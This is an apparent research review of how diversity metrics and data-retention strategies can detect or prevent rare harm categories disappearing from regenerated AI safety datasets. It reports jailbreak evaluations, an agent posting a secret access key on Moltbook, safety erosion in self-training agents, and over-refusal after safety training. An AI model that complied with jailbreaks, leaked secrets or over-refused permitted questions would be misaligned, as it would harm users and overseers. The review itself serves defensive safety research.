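A Hill number is the effective number of categories in a dataset. A dataset with a Hill number of 8 is as varied, by that measure, as one with eight equally common categories.

At q = 0, every category that has any examples counts equally, so D₀ is simply the number of categories present. The formula has no value at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of the entropy:

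D₁ = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

*BeDivFuzz* (2022), a paper that applies the method to software testing, interprets D₁ as the effective number of "typical" species. D₂ is 1 divided by the chance that two random examples belong to the same category. As q rises further, the most common category increasingly determines the result.

Suppose ten categories in a safety dataset each have 9.9% of the examples, and two others, partner control and nerve agents, each have 0.5%. If the next round loses both of these, the remaining ten each have 10%.

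| Order q | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 10.81 | 10 | 7% |
| 1 | 10.41 | 10 | 4% |
| 2 | 10.20 | 10 | 2% |

The differences come from raising each share to the power q. A large category in this example is about 20 times the size of a small one. It adds about 392 times as much to the sum at q = 2, 4.4 times as much at q = 0.5, and the same amount at q = 0.

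D₀, the number of categories present, is therefore the Hill number most sensitive to the loss of rare harms. But like a coverage count with a threshold of one, it falls only when a category has no examples left, and even then a labeller can hide the fall by wrongly assigning other examples to that category.

D₁ and D₂ change before a category disappears, but changes in large categories can outweigh the effect of losing a small one. Suppose fraud begins with 30% of the examples, nine other large categories share 69% equally, and two small categories have 0.5% each. A new quota then sets the ten large categories at 10% each and drops the small ones. D₁ rises from 8.9 to 10 and D₂ rises from 7.0 to 10, while D₀ falls from 12 to 10.

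### The Vendi score

Hill numbers require category labels. The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates an effective number of different examples from their similarities alone. A developer gives every pair of examples a similarity, with 1 meaning identical, and arranges these values in a matrix. Dividing the matrix by the number of examples gives eigenvalues that add up to 1, as category shares do. The score applies the formula for D₁ to these eigenvalues, which are written λᵢ in the general version:

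Vendi score of order q = (sum of λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, introduced the versions with other values of q. They proved that if examples of the same kind are identical and examples of different kinds have no similarity, the eigenvalues equal the shares of the kinds, so the Vendi score equals the Hill number of the same order. If a similarity measure treated all fraud prompts as identical and partner-control prompts as completely different from them, the table of Hill numbers would also give the Vendi scores.

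Variation among real examples of the same kind makes it harder to choose the score's order. Pasarkar and Dieng tested different orders on simulated shapes of a small molecule. Removing one shape that made up about 1% of the samples clearly changed the score at orders 0.5 and 1, but had little effect at very low or very high orders. They suggest that very low orders detect rare kinds only when there is little variation within each kind, while the score at the highest order depends on the largest kinds.

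This is encouraging for categories with 1% of the data, but partner control makes up only 0.1% of the dataset of 10,000. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) found the score promising as a supplementary tool for spotting new virus variants over time. Spotting variants is probably easier, because a successful variant keeps growing, whereas a rare harm is already a tiny part of the data before it disappears.

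### Scores that rise while harms disappear

Paraphrases of common harms can raise the Vendi score at every order, even as rare harms disappear. As a simplified example, suppose that in the dataset with ten large categories and two small ones, prompts in the same category begin with identical embeddings and prompts in different categories have a similarity of 0.

In the next round, both small categories disappear. The generator rewrites half of the prompts in each remaining category in a different style, and the new prompts have a similarity of 0.5 to the old ones. They still ask for the same things. For example, a request for a phishing email is worded formally instead of in slang.

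| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Categories present | 12 | 10 |
| Average distance | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 10.8 | 18.7 |
| Vendi score, order 1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Vendi score, order 2 | 10.2 | 16.0 |

Each large category now contributes two eigenvalues, 0.075 and 0.025, instead of one. The extra variety within the ten large categories far outweighs the loss of the two small ones. A lower order doesn't help, because it gives more weight to small differences in style as well as to rare harms.

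The scores correctly measure how varied the embeddings are, and mislead only developers who use them to judge how many harms the data cover.

### Comparison with a reference set

A reference set allows a developer to look for particular content that has disappeared. Researchers who evaluate image generators often separate precision, the proportion of generated examples that resemble real ones, from recall, the proportion of real examples that the generator's output covers. A simple version of recall for text is

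recall = (reference examples with a generated example within distance r) / (all reference examples)

Swapping the generated and reference examples gives precision. A generator that writes only realistic fraud prompts could have high precision and low recall.

Overall recall can still be high after rare harms disappear from the data. If a human-written reference set of 2,000 prompts includes ten about partner control and ten about nerve agents, losing both categories lowers recall from 100% to 99%. A developer who calculates recall separately for each category would see it fall to zero for those two. Only the reference set needs labels, and people can check those once and reuse them in every round.

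The distance r is difficult to choose. If it is too large, a harmless question about setting up a family plan may count as covering the reference prompt about a wife's location, and if it is too small, even a good paraphrase may not count. Comparing the reference set only with prompts labelled as harmful reduces the risk of counting harmless ones, if the labels are right.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, avoid choosing a fixed distance. Their fidelity score measures how close the data lie to the nearest reference content. Their diversity score measures the extra movement needed to reproduce the reference set's proportions as well:

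diversity = exp(−(W − W₀) / κ)

W is the average distance examples must move, under the most efficient plan, for the dataset to match the reference distribution. W₀ is the average distance from an example to the nearest reference content, and κ is the average distance between two random reference examples. The score is 1 when matching the reference proportions takes no movement beyond W₀.

The ten-category dataset without paraphrases scores 0.989 against a twelve-category reference if all categories are equally far apart. An overall reference-based score can therefore miss a rare harm, for the same reason that overall recall can.

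Using academic papers and Wikipedia text, Wang and colleagues compared datasets covering one to ten subjects with reference datasets covering all ten. The diversity score rose steadily as they added subjects, while fidelity usually changed little. Each subject made up a substantial share of the reference data, unlike a rare harm in safety data.

Their second experiment, on synthetic mathematics problems, is closer to regeneration from a few seeds. They took between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and asked GPT-4.1 to write enough variants of them to make datasets of similar size. They then trained a small Llama model on each dataset. Across the seven datasets, the diversity score correlated with accuracy on real test questions at 0.973. The correlation for fidelity was −0.670 and not statistically significant.

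They had GPT-4.1 rewrite every original problem once and used the rewrites as the reference, because using the originals would have mixed differences in writing style with differences in mathematical content. A developer could prepare a safety reference in the same way, but people would need to check that the rewrites had kept the subtle cases.

### Agreement with human judgement

People find diversity hard to judge. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human annotators agreed substantially less about diversity than about quality. Human judgment is therefore an uncertain standard for testing diversity metrics.

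*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 diversity metrics on sets of everyday sentences. GPT-4o judged which of two sets was more diverse, and its choices matched those of human annotators 80.6% of the time. On the main dataset, embedding metrics agreed with GPT-4o in 72–81% of comparisons, while Self-BLEU agreed in only 48–53%, about the rate expected by chance.

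In one comparison, two sets of sentences were both about a couple, a dog and a walk in the park. The first set described several situations, including a walk without the dog, while the second mostly rephrased one. Self-BLEU ranked the second set as more diverse, but a Vendi score of order 0.5, calculated from embeddings, was higher for the first (2.69 compared with 1.92).

Much of self-BLEU's poor result came from badly written sentences. When both sets were well written, the version based on three-word runs agreed with GPT-4o in 67–74% of comparisons. For nonsensical or scrambled sentences, agreement fell to 28–40%, because random word order creates new three-word runs. A diversity score based on wording could therefore fall after a developer removes garbled prompts from a safety dataset, even if the dataset still covers every harm.

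The advantage of embedding metrics also varied by task. On a dataset of explanations of why statements make no sense, both kinds of metric agreed with GPT-4o about 77% of the time.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared diversity scores from a language-model judge, embeddings and n-grams on creative writing. The three mostly agreed on which generation methods produced more diverse writing, but agreed less about individual outputs. Their agreement on average diversity does not show that any of them would detect ten missing prompts among 10,000.

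### Tests with known changes

A researcher can test a diversity metric without asking for judgements by changing the data in a known way and checking whether the metric changes accordingly. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) did this for embedding metrics in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separated diversity into variety (how many topics there are), balance (how evenly the examples are spread over them) and disparity (how different the topics are), then built sequences of datasets in which only one of these changed.

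No metric responded to only one property. The widely used average distance performed much worse on Wikipedia sentences than on artificial data, and several alternatives beat it. Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each example's distances to the others are distributed, performed best overall. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct order of the datasets, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score of order 1.

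Su and colleagues recommend two other metrics for measuring the number of topics alone: the average distance from each example to its nearest neighbour, and the total length of the shortest network that connects all the examples.

These recommendations may not extend to rare harms. Each dataset contained 10,000 sentences, and the tests of variety divided them evenly among 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics, so even the smallest topics had about 200 sentences. A metric that detects the loss of ten topics that size could still miss the loss of one category with ten examples.

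The choice of embedding model also changed some results. A model designed to represent writing style could not measure variety in meaning, and average distance performed differently across models designed to represent meaning. Using different embedding models for successive rounds could therefore change the diversity score even if the data had not changed.

### Prediction of training results

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, examined whether diversity metrics predict a trained model's performance. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 general instructions, trained Llama-3-8B on each, and tested the models on two benchmarks of general helpfulness. They repeated the comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets. The table gives the average of two standard correlation measures.

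| Metric | What it measures | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Different words as a share of all words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Total pairwise distance | Overall spread of meaning | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | How closely the dataset covers a larger pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Cluster entropy | How evenly the dataset covers groups in the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
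| NovelSum | Differences between neighbours, adjusted for crowded regions | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Diversity of wording was a poor predictor of performance for both models, but cluster entropy was a fairly good one. Cluster entropy is the logarithm of the Hill number D₁, calculated over groups found by an algorithm instead of over harm categories.

Yang and colleagues' NovelSum had the highest correlation for both models. It gives more weight to differences between close neighbours, so near-duplicates lower the score. Its correlation depended on the settings, and fell to 0.55 for Llama without the extra weight for close neighbours.

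A metric that predicts general helpfulness may fail to detect that a harm is missing from the safety data. Neither benchmark was designed to test whether a model refuses to help someone control their partner, so a model could lose the ability to refuse such requests without scoring lower. To validate a metric for this purpose, a researcher would need to remove harms of different sizes from the data and measure both the metric and the trained model's behaviour.

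### Comparing two rounds

Several metrics together can reveal changes that a single metric would miss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports four for each task, which are measures of wording, distance in meaning and contradictions between outputs, plus the Vendi score. When comparing two rounds of safety data, a developer should draw equal-sized samples and use the same embedding model and cleaning steps for both.

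The developer should also calculate some metrics within each harm category. If ten varied partner-control prompts turn into ten similar requests for spyware, the Vendi score for the whole dataset will barely move. The score for those ten prompts alone can range from 1 to 10 and should fall clearly. People still need to read the prompts, because a few harassment prompts mislabelled as partner control would raise the category's score.

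| Question about the new round | Suitable metric | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has the wording become more repetitive? | Distinct-n, self-BLEU or compression ratio | Changes in which harms the data cover |
| Has the overall range of meanings narrowed? | Graph Entropy or the Vendi score of order 1 | Rare losses, especially when common harms gain paraphrases |
| Has a listed category disappeared? | D₀, with the counts behind it | Mislabelled examples and harms outside the taxonomy |
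| Have the category sizes become less equal? | D₁ or D₂ | A rare loss when large categories become more equal |
| Has content in the human-written data disappeared? | Recall for each category of the reference set | Harms absent from the reference set |
| Have examples of one harm become too similar? | Vendi score within that category | Whether the examples still belong there |

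## Whether gaps in the data become gaps in the model's behaviour

A harm that disappears from a safety dataset matters only if models trained on that dataset handle the harm worse. The argument that regeneration makes models less safe therefore has four premises:

1. Developers build new safety data from the output of earlier rounds.
2. Rare harms disappear from the data as they do so.
3. Nothing else puts those harms back.
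4. A model trained without examples of a harm handles that harm worse.

All four must hold for the same pipeline. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance of being true.

The most direct test would regenerate a safety dataset over several rounds, count the harm categories after each round, and train a model on each version. A search found no experiment that did even the first two steps, but it did find research on related problems. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) examines recursive self-training in models that write programs, and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) covers several rounds of training on general instructions. The argument about safety data therefore depends on separate evidence for each premise.

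### Where new safety data come from

Developers of safety data have described short chains of reuse. The SingGuard Team, for example, used accepted examples from its first pass as seeds for a second pass and then stopped. A longer chain could pass through several organisations without anyone recording it. One team might fine-tune an open model on model-written safety data, and another might then use that model to generate more.

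*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* gives an example of a planned series of rounds, starting with a verified dataset, such as one written by people. In each round, the pipeline generates many candidates, selects a fixed number that target the current model's weaknesses, and has a strong labeller supply the answers. It then adds these examples to all the earlier data and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model.

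A safety team that copied this design would keep its seed data and not train each model on top of the last, and so avoid much of the danger from drift. But it could still overlook a missing harm. The paper defines model collapse as a decline in performance on held-out data (data kept out of training), so the loss of partner control from the data would count as collapse only if the held-out data tested for it.

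Mathematics and experiments on ordinary text and images strongly support the premise that rare harms disappear. But in safety data, researchers have measured losses only within single rounds of regeneration.

### What could put a lost harm back

Human-written data, older datasets and the generator's pretraining can all restore examples of a harm that the safety data has lost. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested mixtures of general data that were up to 50% model-written, over one to three rounds. Performance held up when the synthetic share was 10–20% and fell at higher shares. However, the experiment did not focus on rare content, and a safety dataset written mostly by models would be outside the range it tested.

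Automated red teaming, in which models write test attacks, could also restore a lost harm to the data. Suppose a developer rewards the attacking model for each harmful prompt that a classifier fails to flag. If the classifier misses 5% of fraud prompts and 55% of partner-control prompts, a partner-control prompt brings 11 times as much reward on average as a fraud prompt. The reward therefore favours the missing harm, and the attacker should write more partner-control prompts until the developer adds them to the training data and the classifier improves.

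The correction works only if the attacker still writes some partner-control prompts and the judge labels them harmful. A judge trained on the same incomplete data might label the question about the family plan harmless and give no reward for it. The attacker may also find one successful kind of prompt and repeat it, as Ferbach and colleagues' results on fixed rewards suggest.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* gives an extreme example of lost variety in a safety-data generator guided by reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. When the generator moved too far from its original model, it began to produce repetitive code comments and strings of quotation marks and the word "and". This failure is easy to notice and provides little evidence about whether rare harms disappear from fluent prompts. To find out, a developer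 would need to count the harm categories among successful attacks in each round.

### The claim that isolated systems always become less safe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a group of AI agents cannot stay safe if it keeps learning from its own output without any outside input. Their mathematics covers both the loss of rare content and its effect on behaviour.

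They compare the system with an ideal distribution π\*, which gives every possible output the probability it should have under human safety standards. Pₜ is the distribution from which the system draws its training data in round t. They define coverage as the share of the ideal distribution that the system still produces with at least some threshold probability τ:

coverage in round t = sum of π\*(z) over all outputs z with Pₜ(z) ≥ τ

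Suppose refusals of partner-control requests make up 0.1% of the ideal output. If the probability of every such refusal falls below the threshold, coverage drops by 0.1 percentage points.

This measure applies the threshold to individual outputs, whereas coverage of a harm taxonomy counts examples in each category. A thousand different refusals could therefore each fall below the threshold while their total probability stayed the same. Developers also cannot calculate the measure directly, because nobody has written down the ideal distribution.

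The argument for decline has four steps:

- A finite sample of N outputs contains nothing from a region A with probability (1 − Pₜ(A))^N. This is the same formula as for drift.
- Training makes the sampled outputs more likely. If a region is absent from the sample, nothing in the update directly maintains its probability, so it has no "maintenance signal".
- The region's probability then shrinks, which makes it more likely to be absent from the next sample.
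- The system moves away from the ideal, either by producing unsafe output instead or by repeating a few kinds of safe output.

The first two steps are sound for the kind of training the paper analyses. The third needs an extra assumption, because the lack of a direct signal does not by itself make the probability fall.

Wang and colleagues also rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. It states that processing data cannot create new information about the data's source. If Θₜ stands for the agents' parameters in round t, the inequality is

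I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality rules out a gain but allows the information to stay the same. A system would lose none if it never changed its parameters or changed them only reversibly. The theorem therefore does not support the paper's statement that this information "inevitably degrades".

Information about safety also differs from safe behaviour. A model could identify exactly which requests are harmful and still help with them. It could also become safer without new information from outside. Wang and colleagues, for example, let a system filter its own output before training. If 90% of the output is safe, and the filter accepts 95% of safe outputs but only 50% of unsafe ones, about 94.5% of the training data will be safe. The proportion of unsafe outputs would fall, though the variety of safe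 ones might still shrink.

The decline comes from an assumption called "locality of maintenance". It applies when a sample contains nothing from region A or its neighbourhood, meaning outputs related closely enough to maintain it. In that case, the region's expected probability in the next round is at most

(1 − η) × Pₜ(A) + r

Here η is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and r is a remainder that depends on the sample size. If η were 0.1 and r were zero, ten consecutive absences would reduce the region's expected probability to at most 35% of its starting value.

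The assumption that gaps in the data become gaps in behaviour suits a model that counts words, where the probability of anything absent from the sample immediately falls to zero. It is less certain for a language model, which uses the same parameters for many kinds of output. Training it to refuse requests for help with stalking might also maintain its refusals to help someone control a partner. This depends on how similar two harms must be for training on one to maintain refusals about the other, which Wang and colleagues do not measure.

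Even if the assumption is true, the region's probability need not fall on average. Under pure drift, a category missing from the sample drops to zero, but its expected share does not change. Such a loss is permanent under drift only because a category cannot recover from zero, whereas a language model usually gives even rare outputs some probability.

The paper's formal conclusions are weaker than its claim of impossibility. The main theorem refers to "systematic decay pressure", and the corollary describes what isolated systems typically do. They show how safety could decline, but do not prove that it always will.

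### Twenty rounds without a control group

Wang and colleagues also experimented with agents built on Qwen3-8B, the small open model that López-Ávila and colleagues used. In one system, they used reinforcement learning to train an agent to answer questions that another agent wrote, and used the results to help train the questioner. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. Each system ran for 20 rounds.

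After each round, the researchers tested 50 harmful requests with a standard jailbreak attack, which tries to make a model ignore its safety training. They rated the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The reinforcement-learning system's average rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and attacks on it succeeded more often. The memory system's average rose less, but its accuracy on a truthfulness test fell more sharply.

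The increase is consistent with a loss of safety, but the paper describes no control group or repeated runs. The researchers could have trained one copy of the same model for the same amount on human-written questions, and another with safety examples added in every round. Without such comparisons, they cannot tell whether isolation caused the increase or whether any further training would have done the same.

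The experiments also do not closely test the theory, which assumes that each agent trains to reproduce a sample of the system's text. One system used reinforcement learning instead, and the other stored memories. The researchers did not measure coverage, and neither system learned from regenerated safety data. The results on the 50 attack requests therefore cannot show whether a rare harm had disappeared from a dataset and whether its loss made the agents less safe.

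The paper's other evidence comes from posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one example, agents adopted an invented religion and added to it. In another, which the paper classifies as a "collusion attack", an agent posted a secret access key. Other agents joined in the joke but also warned against using the key and advised replacing it. These examples show how agents can influence one another in conversation, but not what happens over successive rounds of training or what the same agents would have done elsewhere.

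### Refusals after training on ordinary answers

An experiment on one round of ordinary question-and-answer data suggests why a control group matters. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared the effects of answers written by people, by a single model and by several models. They took Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and made versions in which language models answered the same questions.

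One Llama model wrote all the answers in each single-source dataset, while four models of similar size wrote those in each multi-source dataset. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on these datasets. They tested the fine-tuned models on 886 harmful requests and on 1,120 prompts that combined harmful requests with jailbreak instructions. A language-model judge rated each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored 4 or 5.

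| Fine-tuned model | Source of the answers | Plain requests | With jailbreak instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 8B | One small model | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 8B | Four small models | 2.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama 8B | People | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| Llama 70B | No fine-tuning | 5.5% | 14.1% |
| Llama 70B | One small model | 7.7% | 64.1% |
| Llama 70B | Four small models | 1.9% | 39.6% |
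| Llama 70B | One medium model | 5.9% | 21.9% |
| Llama 70B | Four medium models | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| Llama 70B | One large model | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Llama 70B | Four large models | 6.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 70B | People | 23.7% | 48.4% |

Every kind of fine-tuning made both models more likely to give seriously harmful responses to jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning on human-written answers also caused by far the largest increase in such responses to plain requests. A rise in harmfulness after further training, including the rise in the closed system of Qwen3-8B agents, is therefore weak evidence that isolation from human data caused it.

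Models trained on data from four small models gave fewer harmful responses to jailbreak prompts than those trained on data from one small model, but the pattern reversed when medium or large models generated the data. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from several large models may give conflicting training signals and so weaken the trained model's safety behaviour.

These results also show that more diverse training data does not always make models safer. Human answers had more varied wording than the synthetic ones, and training on them made the models better at predicting human text. Multi-source data usually had similar but smaller advantages over single-source data. But the models trained on human answers did worst on plain harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human data changed the models' output more and may have overwritten their safety training. The poor results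 would then come from forgetting rather than from a gap in safety data.

The experiment can't show what happens to a particular rare harm. None of the datasets was designed to teach refusal, and the researchers did not remove a harm from any of them. The 1,120 jailbreak prompts contain only 40 different harmful requests, five from each of eight categories. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also the starting point for one of the models under test. The researchers say human checks would increase confidence in its ratings.

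### Training a classifier without certain harms

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests more directly whether a classifier needs examples of a harm to recognise it. The researchers trained a small classifier on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or unsafe. They then trained another version after removing all examples of four randomly chosen harmful topics. The table gives each version's F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100.

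| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assistance with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier handled three of the four topics about as well without examples of them. This may be partly because related harms remained in the data. For instance, WildGuardMix has a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm, and its examples could substitute for the missing examples of disinformation.

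The classifier's F1 score for copyright fell sharply when its training data contained no examples of copyright violations. If every test prompt on this topic was unsafe, the scores imply that it missed about 23% of violations with full training and 55% without those examples. Missing more than half would leave a serious gap, although the developers call the lower score reasonable for an unseen topic.

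Another result suggests why copyright was different. The classifier also highlights the words that make a prompt unsafe, and even with full training it did this worse for copyright than for any other topic. A request to reproduce a whole novel may contain no word that looks dangerous, and the same is true of the question about a wife's location on a family plan. Examples of stalking might teach a classifier to recognise a request for spyware, but they seem less likely to teach it to recognise a harmful request that resembles ordinary technical support.

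This experiment is the closest evidence from safety data on whether missing examples cause worse behaviour. It supports that premise for one topic and counts against it for three. The developers removed a single random selection of topics, completely and all at once, so the experiment does not show how quickly performance falls as a category shrinks from 50 examples to ten and then to none.

### Harms that guardrails cannot name

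Other tests examine harms that are missing from a guardrail's list of categories. *ProGuard* (2025) randomly removed half the categories from several harm taxonomies and asked models whether an unsafe example belonged to one of those that remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign unsafe prompts to the remaining categories even when none fit. The ProGuard model, trained for this task, did better, but most models had difficulty with it.

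The researchers removed categories from the list at test time, not from the models' training data. A model can also recognise that a prompt is harmful and still give it the wrong category. The finding is therefore more relevant to audits that use automatic labels than to refusals.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) reports a similar problem with specialised harms. The researchers tested guardrails on categories such as disclosure of confidential information, using an F1 score that counted a detection only if the guardrail named the right category. Four guardrails scored zero on confidential disclosure with their original taxonomies, which did not include it. After the researchers extended the guardrails to cover the new categories, the scores on confidential disclosure ranged from 0.02 to 0.15.

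The original zeros are partly a result of the scoring, because a guardrail can't name a category it doesn't have. The low scores after the extension are more informative, and suggest that adding a category to a guardrail's instructions may not be enough for the guardrail to use it correctly. But the results varied, and the extended version of ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail model, scored 0.66 on impartiality in financial services.

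*Aegis2.0* suggests that a small share of the training data can be enough for a classifier to learn a category. Privacy violations and malware were fairly infrequent in its data, but its developers report that the guardrail they trained still adjusted its predicted categories to the content of other datasets. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because their comparison with WildGuardMix, which had no usable category labels, relied on topics found by an algorithm.

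### Transfer between harms

Some of the strongest evidence that safety training transfers comes from models that already refuse harmful requests. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) presents a method for keeping such refusals during later fine-tuning. At each step, the method calculates how training on one refusal example would change the model, then removes any part of the new data's update that conflicts with that change.

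The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Without protection, the model complied with 97.4% of harmful test requests. With the method, it complied with none, even though the only safety example was a refusal of a general request to bypass safety checks.

The researchers also found that one general safety example protected against several harms, including malware, fraud and privacy violations, almost as well as a varied batch of 64. An example about one category of harm usually protected against that category, but did not always protect fully against others. They conclude that refusals of different harms depend largely on the same directions of change in the model's parameters.

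This weakens the argument that every missing category will cause a failure, but it concerns a model keeping refusals it had already learned. A single example may be enough to maintain those refusals but not enough to teach a new classifier to recognise partner control. A gap in the data should therefore matter less when a developer further trains an already safe model on regenerated examples than when they train a classifier mostly on them.

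Other studies also find broad effects from refusal training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found refusal examples especially effective at preserving safety during fine-tuning, but left differences between subcategories of harm to future work. In *Safety for Whom?*, training on political manipulation made a model safer on other subjects but also greatly increased over-refusal. A model that refused every question about family plans would refuse the worried husband as well as the controlling partner.

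*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports a safety repair that may not have transferred to physical harm. Ordinary fine-tuning had weakened WildGuard, raising the rate at which attacks got past it from 9.2% to 17.1%. A repair guided by safety examples reduced the overall rate to 3.6%. But for physical harm, the rate was 0% both before and after fine-tuning and rose to 10% after the repair. The paper attributes this to too few physical-harm prompts among the safety examples and recommends selecting the examples by category.

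The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The published percentages are consistent with only ten test prompts on physical harm. If there were only ten, the rise from 0% to 10% came from a single failure.

Small tests make any gap in behaviour harder to detect. The basic set of SORRY-Bench, for instance, has only ten prompts per category. If leaving out a topic raised the share of missed prompts from 23% to 55%, as the copyright scores may imply, a tester would need about 35 prompts on that topic for each version of the classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. This assumes that the two versions are tested on separate prompts.

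## Ways to keep rare harms in the data

A safety dataset can lose a rare harm through drift or selection, or lack it from the start because nobody listed it. Keeping human-written data mainly counters drift, and telling the generator which harms to cover mainly counters selection. Unlisted harms are the hardest to cover because someone has to notice them first.

The evidence for keeping human data comes from ordinary text, images and mathematics. Researchers have tested some ways of steering the generator on real safety data, but they measured average safety or broad harm categories. None followed a rare harm through several rounds of retraining.

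### Replacing old data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison of replacement and accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. They then trained a new model from scratch, either on the new data alone (replacement) or on all the data so far (accumulation). Error on held-out stories kept rising with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation.

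Keeping the old data helped in itself, not only by giving later models more data. The researchers also tried discarding the old data and generating a larger synthetic dataset each round, to match the size of the accumulated one. Error still rose, though more slowly than with smaller datasets.

Their mathematics covers a sequence of simple linear models, each fitted to the noisy output of earlier ones. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, the batch from round i is only about 1/i of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Nearly the same series explains why drift typically moves partner control's share by only about 25% when a developer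 accumulates equal batches.

Their image experiment is less reassuring. They trained a sequence of image generators on photographs of celebrities' faces. Accumulation greatly slowed the decline, and the later faces still varied in major ways, such as gender. But the generators no longer seemed to produce minor details such as glasses and accessories, though the researchers judged this from sample images and did not count the features. This result resembles a safety dataset that keeps examples of fraud but loses examples of partner control.

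Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found the same contrast between replacement and accumulation when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 instructions and responses. They also worked out the result for a bell curve that a developer repeatedly fits to its own samples. With replacement, the variance eventually falls to zero. With accumulation and n samples per round, its expected value settles at this fraction of the original:

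sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With ten samples per round, the curve keeps about 84% of its variance, and with 100 it keeps 98%.

Training on all the data takes more compute as the data grow, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested a version of accumulation in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a random subset of constant size. In five settings, two of which used language models, error rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

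*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but that others collapse severely even when old data remain. Most of these results are also about average error, which can stay stable while rare content disappears.

### Ten human prompts among 100,000

Suppose a developer starts with the hypothetical 10,000 prompts, all written by people, and generates nine more batches of 10,000. The table shows the expected number of partner-control prompts in the final training set under three assumptions about the generated batches.

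| Training data | Batches keep the category's share | Pipeline accepts 70% of the category and 90% of the rest | Batches contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: latest 10,000 only | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Accumulation: all 100,000 | 100 | 64 | 10 |
| Fixed budget: random 10,000 of the 100,000 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The first column shows only averages. When each round's data replaces the previous round's, drift has a 15% chance of removing the category within nine rounds, whereas accumulation always keeps the ten original prompts in the pool.

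Accumulation also weakens selection. The ninth new batch makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data, so it lowers the category's share by about 2%, compared with 22% under replacement. The share keeps falling, but at that stage, doubling the accumulated data lowers it by only about 14%.

With a fixed budget, the model may never be trained on rare prompts that the developer has kept, as the last column shows. If the generator refuses to write partner-control prompts, or a filter rejects them all, the only ones left among the 100,000 prompts are the ten written by humans. A random sample of 10,000 will contain one of them on average, with a 35% chance of containing none (37% if the developer samples with replacement). After 20 synthetic batches, the chance of drawing none is 61%.

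### A protected archive of rare cases

A protected archive is a set of human-written examples that the developer adds to every training set, so the rare harms it covers stay in the data. Keeping a random sample of the original data can still lose them. Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation of their language-model experiment. If a developer did the same with the hypothetical dataset, each of the ten partner-control prompts would have a one-in-ten chance of being kept, and there would be a 35% chance that none of them were. An archive could include all ten and take up only 0.1% of a 10,000-example training set.

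Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar measure, setting real data aside for future use, and say that leading AI laboratories have already collected such data. They mean general training data, not examples of rare harms. None of the experiments described here compares an archive of rare harms with random retention, so the case for such an archive rests on the mathematics of sampling.

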